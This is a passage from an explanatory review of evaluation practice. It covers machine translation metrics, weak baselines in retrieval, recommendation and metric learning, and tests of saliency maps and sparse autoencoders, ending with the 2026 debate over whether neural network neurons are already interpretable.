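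The older metrics also compared well with some newer ones in the 2025 metrics contest. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports the soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model that the organisers asked to grade translations, scored 0.849. chrF, which matches sequences of characters instead of words, scored 0.789 and BLEU 0.770. COMET-22, which had beaten BLEU three years earlier, scored 0.709. On individual passages, chrF did better than GPT-4.1.

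Systems that had been optimised for metrics may explain part of COMET's fall. When Lavie and colleagues recalculated the scores on a selected set of systems to examine this problem, COMET-22 rose to 0.770, level with BLEU. The texts were also longer and harder than in earlier years, and the languages more varied. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis.

They also included a control, a program that scores a translation without using the original or the reference, so it can only reward text that looks like a good translation. It reached 0.572, higher than the 0.526 reached by COMETKiwi, an established metric that uses the original.

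A year later, language models used as judges had a clearer lead. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its own translation models, reprints results from the 2026 metrics contest for eight language pairs. A judge based on Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.924 on whole systems, against 0.890 for chrF and 0.862 for COMET-22. It also led by a wide margin on single passages, under a different measure of agreement. These numbers can't be compared directly with those from 2025, because the language pairs and reference translations differ. According to the task description from WMT (2026), the 2026 references were machine translations that people had corrected or software had selected.

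The organisers of the main contest have reduced the role of metrics. In 2025 they used an automatic ranking to choose about 19 systems per language pair for human evaluation. For the next round, WMT (2026) announced that people would evaluate every system by comparing translations side by side, with fewer ratings for the weaker systems.

That seems wise, since metrics are least reliable when the differences are subtle. *In the Blind* (2026) tested three learned metrics on individual passages from WMT 2025 and found that they matched human preferences in 56 to 58 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) found that three neural metrics tended to reverse the human ranking of English translations of Russian memes. The metrics gave higher scores to translations that stayed close to the source, which often doesn't work for jokes.

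Human judgement is a noisy criterion, however. In 2025 the correlation between raters of the same passages ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, and was only 0.23 for Chinese. A researcher who rechecked some Serbian ratings found that raters had missed nonexistent words and marked correct passages as errors. When ten professional annotators scored the same translations for Tencent, their scores had an average standard deviation of about 16 points. Averaging some 400 ratings per system, as WMT does, removes most of the random disagreement but not any bias the raters share.

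### What carried the progress

Even allowing for such noise, machine translation has improved enormously, and for many widely spoken languages the best systems are now competitive with paid professionals. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs, and in ten of those it equalled or beat the professional translation. Human translations were in the top group for six of the 15 pairs that had them. They came from agencies and weren't revised repeatedly, as a published book would be, but they still won clearly in Icelandic and Japanese. For Maasai, every translation, including the human one, scored below 10 out of 100.

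A long series of small BLEU gains explains this poorly. Gemini is a general-purpose model, and the organisers gave it the same plain instructions as the other language models they tested. All but one of the outside teams that year also used language models, and most of those teams adapted an existing one. The largest recent advance therefore came from training big networks on huge amounts of general text, with translation as one ability among many.

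BLEU did help with an earlier step, the transformer, which is the network design behind today's language models. Vaswani and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and their main evidence was its BLEU scores on WMT translation tests. Other groups could then build the same network and enter it in the next contest. A crude metric can be good enough to identify a large improvement, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a one-point gain in a single paper is real.

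The most plausible account is that new architectures, more data and faster computers produced most of the improvement, while WMT's human ratings limited how far the metrics could mislead researchers. No experiment has separated these causes, and the learned metrics probably contributed too. Shy-hunyuan-MT did not deserve its first places in the automatic ranking, but human raters still found it the best of the small open systems in ten language pairs.

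## Document retrieval, recommendation and metric learning

Researchers in document retrieval, recommendation and metric learning also had public data and standard scores, and for years they published steady improvements. Most of these improvements disappeared when other researchers repeated the comparisons with replaced or retuned baselines. These audits mostly kept the data, unlike the ImageNet re-test, which kept the models and replaced the images. They tested whether new methods beat old ones tuned with the same care.

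### Ten years of better search engines

In *ad hoc retrieval*, a program receives a new query and ranks a fixed collection of documents by relevance. Since the early 1990s, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has supplied documents, queries and human judgements of which documents are relevant. Precision at a given rank is the share of documents up to and including that rank that are relevant. The usual score, average precision, is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of all the relevant documents. If a query has two relevant documents and the program ranks them first and fourth, it scores $(1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75$.

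Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues (2009), in *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, collected the results of 108 papers from two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. Many claimed significant improvements, yet scores on the ad hoc collections showed no upward trend. Only three papers beat the best automatic entry from the original competition, even though later researchers had the benefit of hindsight. Terrier, a free search engine, scored 0.248 on the 1998 collection, higher than all but four of the results published since Terrier's release in 2005. Scores on one web search task did continue to improve.

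This can happen without anyone misreporting a result. Suppose 100 documents are relevant to a set of queries, and a basic engine finds 50 of them. It misses 12 of the others because they use different words from the query, such as "automobile" for "car". Three teams work on this problem. One adds a thesaurus, another learns word associations from the collection, and the third searches twice, adding words from the first results to the query. A stronger engine already finds those 12 documents and others.

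| Technique added | Found by basic engine | Found by strong engine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 70 |
| Thesaurus | 62 | 70 |
| Word associations | 61 | 70 |
| Second search | 60 | 69 |

All three teams compare their work with the basic engine and correctly report gains of 20 to 24 percent. But the techniques all recover documents from the same 12, so an engine that combines them finds at most 62 documents, not the 83 that adding up the gains would suggest. That is eight fewer than an engine that existed before the teams started. A significance test can't reveal the problem, because it only checks whether the difference from the chosen baseline could be due to chance.

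Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, looked for this pattern in real systems. They applied nine versions of a technique called diversification to 71 sets of search results that competitors had submitted to TREC. Diversification varies the results so that a search for "jaguar" returns both cats and cars. One version, which used TREC's list of the topics behind each query, significantly improved 18 of the 19 weak entries, 25 of the 42 medium ones and one of the ten strong ones. The six versions without that list did not significantly improve any strong entry, and one of them made eight of the ten significantly worse. The strong entries still had room for improvement, since an ideal reordering of the same documents scored well above what the techniques achieved.

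Kharazmi and colleagues also found seven papers from 2010 to 2012 that proposed or improved diversification techniques and tested them on the same TREC data. None used a baseline from the strong group.

However, Kharazmi and colleagues thought that readers had drawn too strong a conclusion from the 2009 survey. Its graphs combined experiments that gave programs a few words per query with others that gave them a full description. When the researchers compared only the short-query experiments, published results had beaten TREC's best score more than once on every collection they replotted. On two of those collections, most of the published results had beaten it. Retrieval probably improved during that decade, but by much less than the number of significant results suggests.

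### Neural ranking and MS MARCO

By 2018 many retrieval papers used neural networks. Jimmy Lin, a retrieval researcher at the University of Waterloo, suspected that the new models were being compared against weak baselines. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018), he carefully tuned two older methods. BM25, from 1994, scores a document by how often it contains the query's words, with adjustments for rare words and long documents. RM3 adds words from the top results to the query and searches again. Together they reached an average precision of 0.297 on Robust04, a TREC collection from 2004. A recent neural ranker had the same score, and its developers had said that it significantly outperformed competitive baselines.

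*Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gathered 109 papers with results on Robust04 and found no clear improvement between 2005 and 2018. The highest score, 0.369, was from 2009. In 60 percent of the papers, even the best result was below that of untuned RM3.

Yang and colleagues also added five neural rankers to the tuned combination of BM25 and RM3. Only one, DRMM, improved it significantly, from 0.303 to 0.315. This gain was about half the one reported in the original DRMM paper, where DRMM raised a weaker baseline from 0.255 to 0.279. They note that the evidence on additivity is mixed, because a 2017 study found that diversification gains did add up after better tuning.

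Robust04 has only 249 queries, very little data for training a neural network. MS MARCO, a set of benchmarks that Microsoft began releasing in 2016, has hundreds of thousands of queries from its Bing search engine, along with passages that people marked as useful for answering them. In January 2019 Nogueira and Cho entered a ranker based on BERT, a transformer already trained on a large amount of general text. It beat the previous best score by a wide margin, and other groups soon reproduced the result. Lin later retracted his criticisms, according to *MS MARCO* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote with several of the benchmark's organisers.

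To guard against overfitting, the organisers limited how often a group could submit, made every submission public and kept some queries out of the public score. They also ran a yearly TREC contest with new queries, one round of submissions and more thorough relevance judgements from NIST. Networks trained on MS MARCO's sparse labels did much better there too, so they had not merely learned the labels' quirks. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* that systems built on pretrained networks came first for four years, until systems that prompted a large language model beat them in 2023.

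Some changes at the top of the leaderboard were not meaningful. Lin, Campos and colleagues (*Significant Improvements over the State of the Art?*, 2021) observe that people who announced a new best score almost never tested whether the difference was significant. When the organisers resampled the document leaderboard's queries 1,000 times, the top entry stayed first in 91 percent of the samples, but the fifth entry stayed fifth in only 23 percent.

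The large gain was real, but the leaderboard was only partly responsible for it. BERT came from natural language processing, and rankers built on it improved with more training data. MS MARCO provided that data and a common way to check the result.

### Recommendation

Recommender systems suggest products, films or songs. In the most common research task, a program receives a table of which users chose which items, with some choices removed, and ranks the other items for each user. It scores well if it ranks the removed choices near the top.

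Neural networks came to dominate recommendation research in the late 2010s, and nearly every paper reported an advance. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, identified 26 relevant papers from major conferences and could reproduce the experimental set-up of 12. They ran each method with its developers' own code, data and scoring rules, nearly always with the settings the developers had reported as best. They compared these methods with simple baselines, trying 50 settings for each baseline. The simple methods beat 11 of the 12 neural ones. The exception, Mult-VAE, was clearly better on only one dataset.

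*Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019), an earlier version of the study, includes the example of CMN, a neural method from 2018 that had beaten every baseline in its original paper. On CiteULike-a, one of its three datasets, CMN placed the removed item among its top five suggestions for 80.7 percent of users. A simple method that takes short random walks between users and items did so for 82.3 percent. On another dataset, Epinions, CMN scored 42.0 percent and beat all the simple personalised methods, but recommending the most popular items to everyone, which the original paper had not tried, scored 54.3 percent.

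The most striking cause Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found was poorly tuned baselines. In at least seven of the 12 cases, researchers had also used test scores to decide when to stop training or which result to report. One data split differed so much from a random one that the method's advantage disappeared when the auditors made a new split. The 12 papers used 18 datasets between them, so their results were hard to compare.

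Later papers also used weak methods as baselines. Many compared their own methods with Neural Collaborative Filtering, although it did no better than older techniques. On a standard set of film ratings, it took four hours to train, while a more accurate linear model took about 12 seconds.

Audits from 2025 and 2026 found the same problems. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) examined systems that try to infer why someone is browsing. Shehzad and colleagues could run the code for five of 13 papers, and each of the five did worse than at least one traditional method. In one dataset, the training and test data overlapped for 17,290 of 23,566 users. *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress* (Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) tested four recommenders based on diffusion, a technique from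 image generation. For each paper, at least one existing method did as well or better, and some diffusion models' scores varied by up to 18 percent between runs. Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2026) covered nine models in the published version and could fully reproduce only a quarter of the reported results.

These audits aren't independent, since Ferrari Dacrema worked on all of them and Jannach on most. Other groups have reached similar conclusions about particular methods, but Benigni and colleagues also cite a comparison in which some graph-based networks beat traditional methods on some datasets. Researchers now share code more often, but they have been slower to develop a common test. In September 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Eval4DiRec* that diffusion recommenders still lacked a unified benchmark, and released a framework for 14 of them.

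### Metric learning

Metric learning trains a network to represent images so that similar ones are close together and different ones are far apart. It is useful for image search and for checking whether two photographs show the same face. Much of the research consists of proposing new *loss functions*, formulas for the penalty that training tries to reduce. The triplet loss, from 2006, compares an image with another of the same class, at distance $d_{\text{same}}$, and one of a different class, at distance $d_{\text{diff}}$. The penalty is

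$$\max(0,\; d_{\text{same}} - d_{\text{diff}} + m),$$

which is zero once the image from the other class is farther away by at least the margin $m$. The contrastive loss, also from 2006, works on pairs of images.

Many papers reported that their new losses beat the contrastive loss by more than 100 percent and the triplet loss by nearly 50 percent. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found that these gains came largely from poor versions of the old losses. Some of the old losses' low scores apparently came from a 2016 paper that used one triplet for every three images in a training batch. A batch with four images from each of eight classes contains $32 \times 3 \times 28 = 2{,}688$ possible triplets, of which this method would use about ten. The 2016 paper also set the margin to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later papers copied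 the low scores instead of rerunning the old losses.

Some papers also gave the new method a better network. One widely cited paper used ResNet50, while the methods it was compared with had used GoogLeNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 scored 49 percent on a standard set of bird photographs and GoogLeNet scored 41 percent. Most papers also had no separate validation data and tuned their methods on the test set.

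Musgrave and colleagues used the same pretrained network and image processing for every loss. They tuned each loss automatically for 50 rounds without using the test classes, then averaged the results of ten training runs. The table shows, for some of the losses, the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

| Loss | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
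| None (pretrained network) | – | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

Metric learning clearly works, since every loss greatly improves on the pretrained network. But 13 years of new losses improved on the contrastive loss by at most about four points, and not at all on bird images. Two of the best losses, CosFace and ArcFace, came from face recognition, and metric learning papers had consistently left such losses out of their comparisons.

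Papers reporting these false gains often gave a theoretical reason for the new loss's success. Musgrave and colleagues point out that if a gain doesn't exist, the explanation for it must be wrong.

### What a field needs besides shared data

Document retrieval, recommendation and metric learning all had public data, yet weak methods survived in them for years. This counts against the premise that shared scores expose methods that don't work, and anyone who compares interpretability only with image classification will miss it. Exposing weak methods seems to require at least three conditions beyond public data and shared scores.

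One safeguard is a strong baseline that everybody uses. TREC recorded the best score on every collection, but few authors or reviewers took notice. Lin contrasts this with language processing, where researchers usually copy the results table from the best previous paper and add a row. That practice would have exposed the weak baselines in many of the retrieval papers, but it works only if the copied results are reliable. In metric learning, copying kept bad numbers in circulation, so someone also has to rerun old methods from time to time.

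Old and new methods also need equal tuning, but researchers have little reason to tune a method they hope to beat as carefully as their own.

Central scoring helps with both problems. Researchers who score their own work can choose the data, the metric and the methods they compare against. For example, the 108 retrieval papers in the 2009 survey used 83 variants of 11 basic test collections. In a contest, the organisers make those choices, and most methods are entered by a team that wants them to win and will tune them properly.

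The origins of the methods that lasted fit this account. BM25 came out of TREC. Matrix factorisation became standard after the Netflix Prize, a public contest that ended in 2009, and is one of the old techniques that neural recommenders failed to beat. Results on MS MARCO established BERT-based rankers. Three examples can't show that central scoring caused the progress, and good methods might have succeeded without it.

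Researchers don't always use a central leaderboard when one is available. Armstrong and colleagues created one for retrieval in 2009, called EvaluatIR, but few researchers adopted it. Lin thinks this is because a researcher who adopts stronger baselines alone will publish fewer papers, so he wanted conferences to reject papers with weak baselines. MS MARCO attracted researchers without such a rule, probably because it also gave them training data that few academics could get elsewhere.

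## Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders

Two of the largest research programmes in interpretability, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, had numerical measures and later acquired shared tests with strong baselines, which retrieval and recommendation researchers lacked for years. The tests soon exposed weak methods, but they were much less useful for showing that a high-scoring method gave a better explanation.

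### Remove and retrain

An obvious way to test a saliency map is to grey out the pixels it ranks highest and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. But a network trained on ordinary photographs may become less accurate because the greyed-out images are unfamiliar, regardless of what the removed pixels contained.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by training new networks on the damaged pictures. Their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), has four steps:

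1. Train a network on a standard image dataset, then use a saliency method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of each image's pixels with an average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

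The new network was trained on images with greyed-out pixels, so a fall in its accuracy should mean that the missing pixels were informative. A better saliency method should produce a larger fall. For comparison, the researchers removed, in separate tests, random pixels and pixels chosen by a simple edge filter that does not use the network.

With a random 90 percent of pixels replaced, the original ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 76.7 percent to 0.5 percent, but a network retrained on images altered this way scored 63.5 percent. More than four-fifths of the original drop therefore occurred because the altered images were unlike those the network was trained on.

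Hooker and colleagues tested three basic methods. Plain gradients measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative signals, and integrated gradients add up the gradients as the image fades in from black. On all three datasets and at every level of removal, these methods did worse than random marking. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, did no better than random, although people often prefer its cleaner-looking maps. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the 15 maps before averaging them and one called VarGrad that takes their variance, far outperformed random marking. Squaring a single map helped only a little, and Hooker and colleagues could not explain why the two variants worked so well.

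They also tried ROAR on artificial data where they knew that only four of the 16 input features carried information, and they deliberately ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless features were gone.

A map that scores below random marking may still be useful. If two pixels carry the same information, a retrained network loses no accuracy when one is removed. Grey pixels along an object's edges might also reveal the object's outline to the retrained network. In addition, the map describes the original network, not the retrained one. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, a 2022 comparison of attribution methods, notes that ROAR measures which inputs matter to a model's overall accuracy, not which ones mattered to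 a particular prediction.

Other groups nevertheless got similar results for integrated gradients. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, because retraining on ImageNet took too much computation, and found that integrated gradients was poor at picking out important pixels despite its attractive mathematical properties. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), networks kept their accuracy until 70 percent of the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest were removed. GradCAM, which draws coarser maps from a network's later layers, did well in both studies. Despite these results, the 2022 comparison used integrated gradients as its representative fast method because it works on many kinds of model.

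### Tests that disagree

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that are less demanding than ROAR. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. In the other, they trained networks on shuffled labels. If a map barely changes in either test, it can't be showing what the network learned. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed the random-weights test because its maps changed little when the later layers were randomized.

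Plain gradients therefore pass this check but do worse than random on ROAR. Both results can hold because a map can depend on the network's weights and still mark the wrong pixels. But a researcher choosing a method would reach different conclusions from different tests. All three basic methods looked effective on the older deletion test, which involved no retraining. Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest, but the methods then scored about the same. Even within ROAR, the best choice depended on the dataset. VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad worked best with plain gradients on ImageNet and food photographs, but with guided backpropagation on bird photographs.

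A score can even improve while the explanation gets worse. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, showed this with a decision tree that predicts which of 12 scribes copied part of a medieval Bible. The tree's rules are short enough to read, so the right explanation is known. They used LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction and reports how closely the two agree. With the original measurements, LIME ranked all the features the tree had used at the top, and the agreement score was 0.13. When they overwrote three randomly chosen features with a meaningless value, LIME got parts of the explanation wrong, but the score rose to 0.39.

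Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez doubt that one benchmark could cover all interpretability methods, because a good explanation depends on who wants it and what they already know. A more basic problem is that people can judge whether a saliency map looks sensible, but not whether it matches what the network did. In translation, by contrast, researchers can ask human raters which metric to believe when metrics disagree.

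### What sparse autoencoders minimise

The same difficulty returned with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers use mainly on language models. At any point inside such a model, its activity is a list of numbers $x$. An SAE turns this into a much longer list $z$, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

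Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets weak features to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to minimise a quantity that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write as

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active features and charges $\lambda$ for each one, which is the sparsity penalty.

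These two aims conflict. Suppose one SAE uses 40 features at a time with an error of 10, and another uses 80 with an error of 7. If $\lambda$ is 0.05, the totals are 12 and 11, so the second SAE is better, but if $\lambda$ is 0.1, they are 14 and 15, so the first is better. No value of $\lambda$ is correct, so papers compared whole curves of error against the number of active features. A new design counted as an improvement if it had a lower error at the same sparsity.

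SAE researchers could easily measure, and steadily improve, how accurately an SAE reconstructs a model's activations with few active features. But this score doesn't depend on what the features mean. Suppose one feature responds to cities and another to London, so a sentence about London activates both. The SAE can use one fewer active feature, with no increase in error, by building "city" into the London feature. Its score improves, but the city feature now responds to every city except London, so anyone using it to find mentions of cities will miss those of London.

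*SAEBench* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, found that gains on the curve did not reliably carry over to other measures. The benchmark covers four kinds of quality, which *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) lists as concept detection, interpretability, reconstruction and the separation of features from one another. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction but far better at keeping features separate, so researchers who looked only at the curve would have rejected the better design. Their training requires a small first group of features to rebuild the activity by itself, then a larger group, and so on, which discourages the SAE from leaving London out of its "city" feature.

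SAEBench's scores are proxies too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that developers use these scores to justify small changes to SAEs and that later work builds on whichever version scored best, so a noisy score could misdirect years of work. It audits six of the measures using an artificial model with about 16,000 known features, so each SAE's true quality can be calculated. This provides an external criterion that is unavailable for real language models, although the artificial model may not reproduce whatever makes real features hard to find.

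### Probing against simple baselines

Another way to judge SAEs is to give them a job that other tools can also do. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) does this with probing. An ordinary linear probe uses a weighted sum of all of a model's activations at one point. If SAE features correspond to real concepts, a probe built from a few of them should need less data and be more robust. The paper therefore tests probes under four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data.

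SAE probes beat ordinary probes on some individual datasets. But when Kantamneni and colleagues added them to a set of ordinary probes and picked the most promising probe for each task, the addition did not consistently improve the results. SAEs also seemed good at finding faulty labels and misleading patterns in datasets, but simple methods then did about as well. Kantamneni and colleagues had looked for the best alternative to their own tool, which the recommendation researchers in Ferrari Dacrema's audits mostly had not done.

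In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported similar results on detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Probes on SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes, particularly on types of request missing from the training data. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half the gap. The team, which had worked extensively on SAEs, then made them a lower priority.

Both studies gave the methods labelled examples of what to look for. SAEs learn from unlabelled activity, so their main advantage should be in finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, and these experiments provide little evidence about that.

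### AxBench and its later entries

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a shared test with two tasks, detecting a concept in a text and *steering* a model. Steering means making the model bring a concept into its answers, often by changing its internal activity as it writes. The test covers two layers in each of two Gemma models from Google, with 500 concepts per layer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs.

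The researchers used 144 training examples for each concept, pairing examples that a language model wrote to contain the concept with examples that did not contain it. The detection test also includes deliberately misleading examples that use a related word in another sense. For the Golden Gate Bridge, one could be a passage about the card game bridge.

For steering, a language model grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($c$), follows the instruction ($i$) and reads as fluent English ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

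$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

A fluent answer that follows the instruction but only partly includes the concept scores $3/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5$. An answer that leaves out the concept scores 0, however good it is otherwise, and so does nonsense that includes the concept.

| Method | How it steers | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Written instructions to include the concept | 0.894 |
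| LoRA | Small trained additions to the model's weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One trained direction in the model's activity | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Average activity with the concept minus average without | 0.239 |
| SAE | The feature labelled with the concept | 0.165 |

SAEs also did poorly at detection. Given one text with the concept and one without, SAEs scored the text with the concept higher about 70 percent of the time. Difference in means, which involves little more than subtracting one average from another, did so about 94 percent of the time.

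Steering scores rose after that. RePS, a later method from the same research group, came substantially closer to the performance of prompting, and HyperSteer, a network that produces a steering direction from a written description of the concept, roughly matched it. Both appeared in 2025, within months of the benchmark. Unlike SAEs, though, both train on examples of the behaviour they should produce.

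SAE scores also rose, because researchers corrected how they chose and labelled features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) observed that many features respond to a concept but have little influence on what the model writes. Using only the features that directly affect the output roughly doubled or tripled SAE steering scores. Jørgensen and Hansen went further and relabelled the features by matching them to tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, SAEs came close to LoRA's score but remained behind prompting.

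Jørgensen and Hansen used the same Gemma Scope SAEs as AxBench, so much of the original low score must have come from poor labels and a poor choice of features. Researchers had underrated SAEs by running them badly, just as they had underrated the older losses in metric learning.

However, their result isn't directly comparable with the original table, because they chose their own concepts, kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, and tuned the steering strength separately for each. AxBench tested features for a long list of concepts, whether or not they looked promising. Jørgensen and Hansen also object that prompting has an unfair advantage, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That matters when judging how well SAEs capture concepts, but someone who only wants to control a model will still choose prompting.

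AxBench scores rose in under two years, and the gains were in control over the model's output. A direction that reliably makes a model talk about baseball has some causal connection with baseball, but the model may not use that direction when it reads a report of a game.

### Was the case for superposition a misreading?

None of these tests examined the main reason for building SAEs. Researchers had found many *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, and the usual explanation was *superposition*. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines this as a network representing more features than its activations have dimensions. A layer of 1,000 neurons might store 5,000 concepts as overlapping patterns, with little confusion as long as only a few concepts are active at once. Each neuron would then be part of many patterns and have no specific meaning by itself,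 so researchers built SAEs to try to recover the patterns.

Anthropic researchers made an influential case for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2023 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's interpretability site. They had considered building models without superposition, but concluded that making a model's activity sparse would not stop individual neurons from responding to several unrelated concepts. In the small model they studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, while the median SAE feature scored 12.

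In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread evidence he had helped to find. In 2019 he and Chris Olah were studying InceptionV1, an image classifier, when they found a car detector that seemed to spread its signal over several neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network stored "car" among unrelated concepts. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons, so nothing was stored there. It was the only such circuit he and Olah ever showed, and he knows of no other published example.

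Another famous InceptionV1 neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026), a report on the news site Newsroom America, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

He blames the network's architecture for the many confusing neurons in its late layers. When he retrained it with later architectural improvements, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for particular kinds. Under superposition, one would instead expect small networks to pack unrelated things together.

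For language models, he proposes that neurons grow offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The result looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't seen the steps. In the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of *neuron poles* (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 percent. He calls these audits preliminary and says the numbers depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

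Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested some of this more exactly on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many small subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in those subnetworks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. In another test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage.

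Comparison with random text is an easy test, since a vague description such as "sport" would often pass. The simulation test is harder to pass, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

### The replies

The first replies to the essay were sharply critical. In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University, a co-author of AxBench, says the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 percent of a top model's workings, and thought the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the claim, according to International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

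More detailed responses came in November. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in error each time. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, as Goodfire's account would suggest, but a larger number of them. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the number of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a complete account of one prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model would have to cover about 286,000 of them.

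The same study found that Goodfire's experiment had left one always-active part of the model untouched. With that part included, the model had kept about 18 percent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 percent, although a better selection method would have needed only 12 percent. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90 percent claim but plans a labelling study to test it.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the result depends on the texts. People want interpretability largely to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail where they matter most. The post suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn on the spot, and asking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does.

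Other work supports part of Cammarata's argument. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and text about the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

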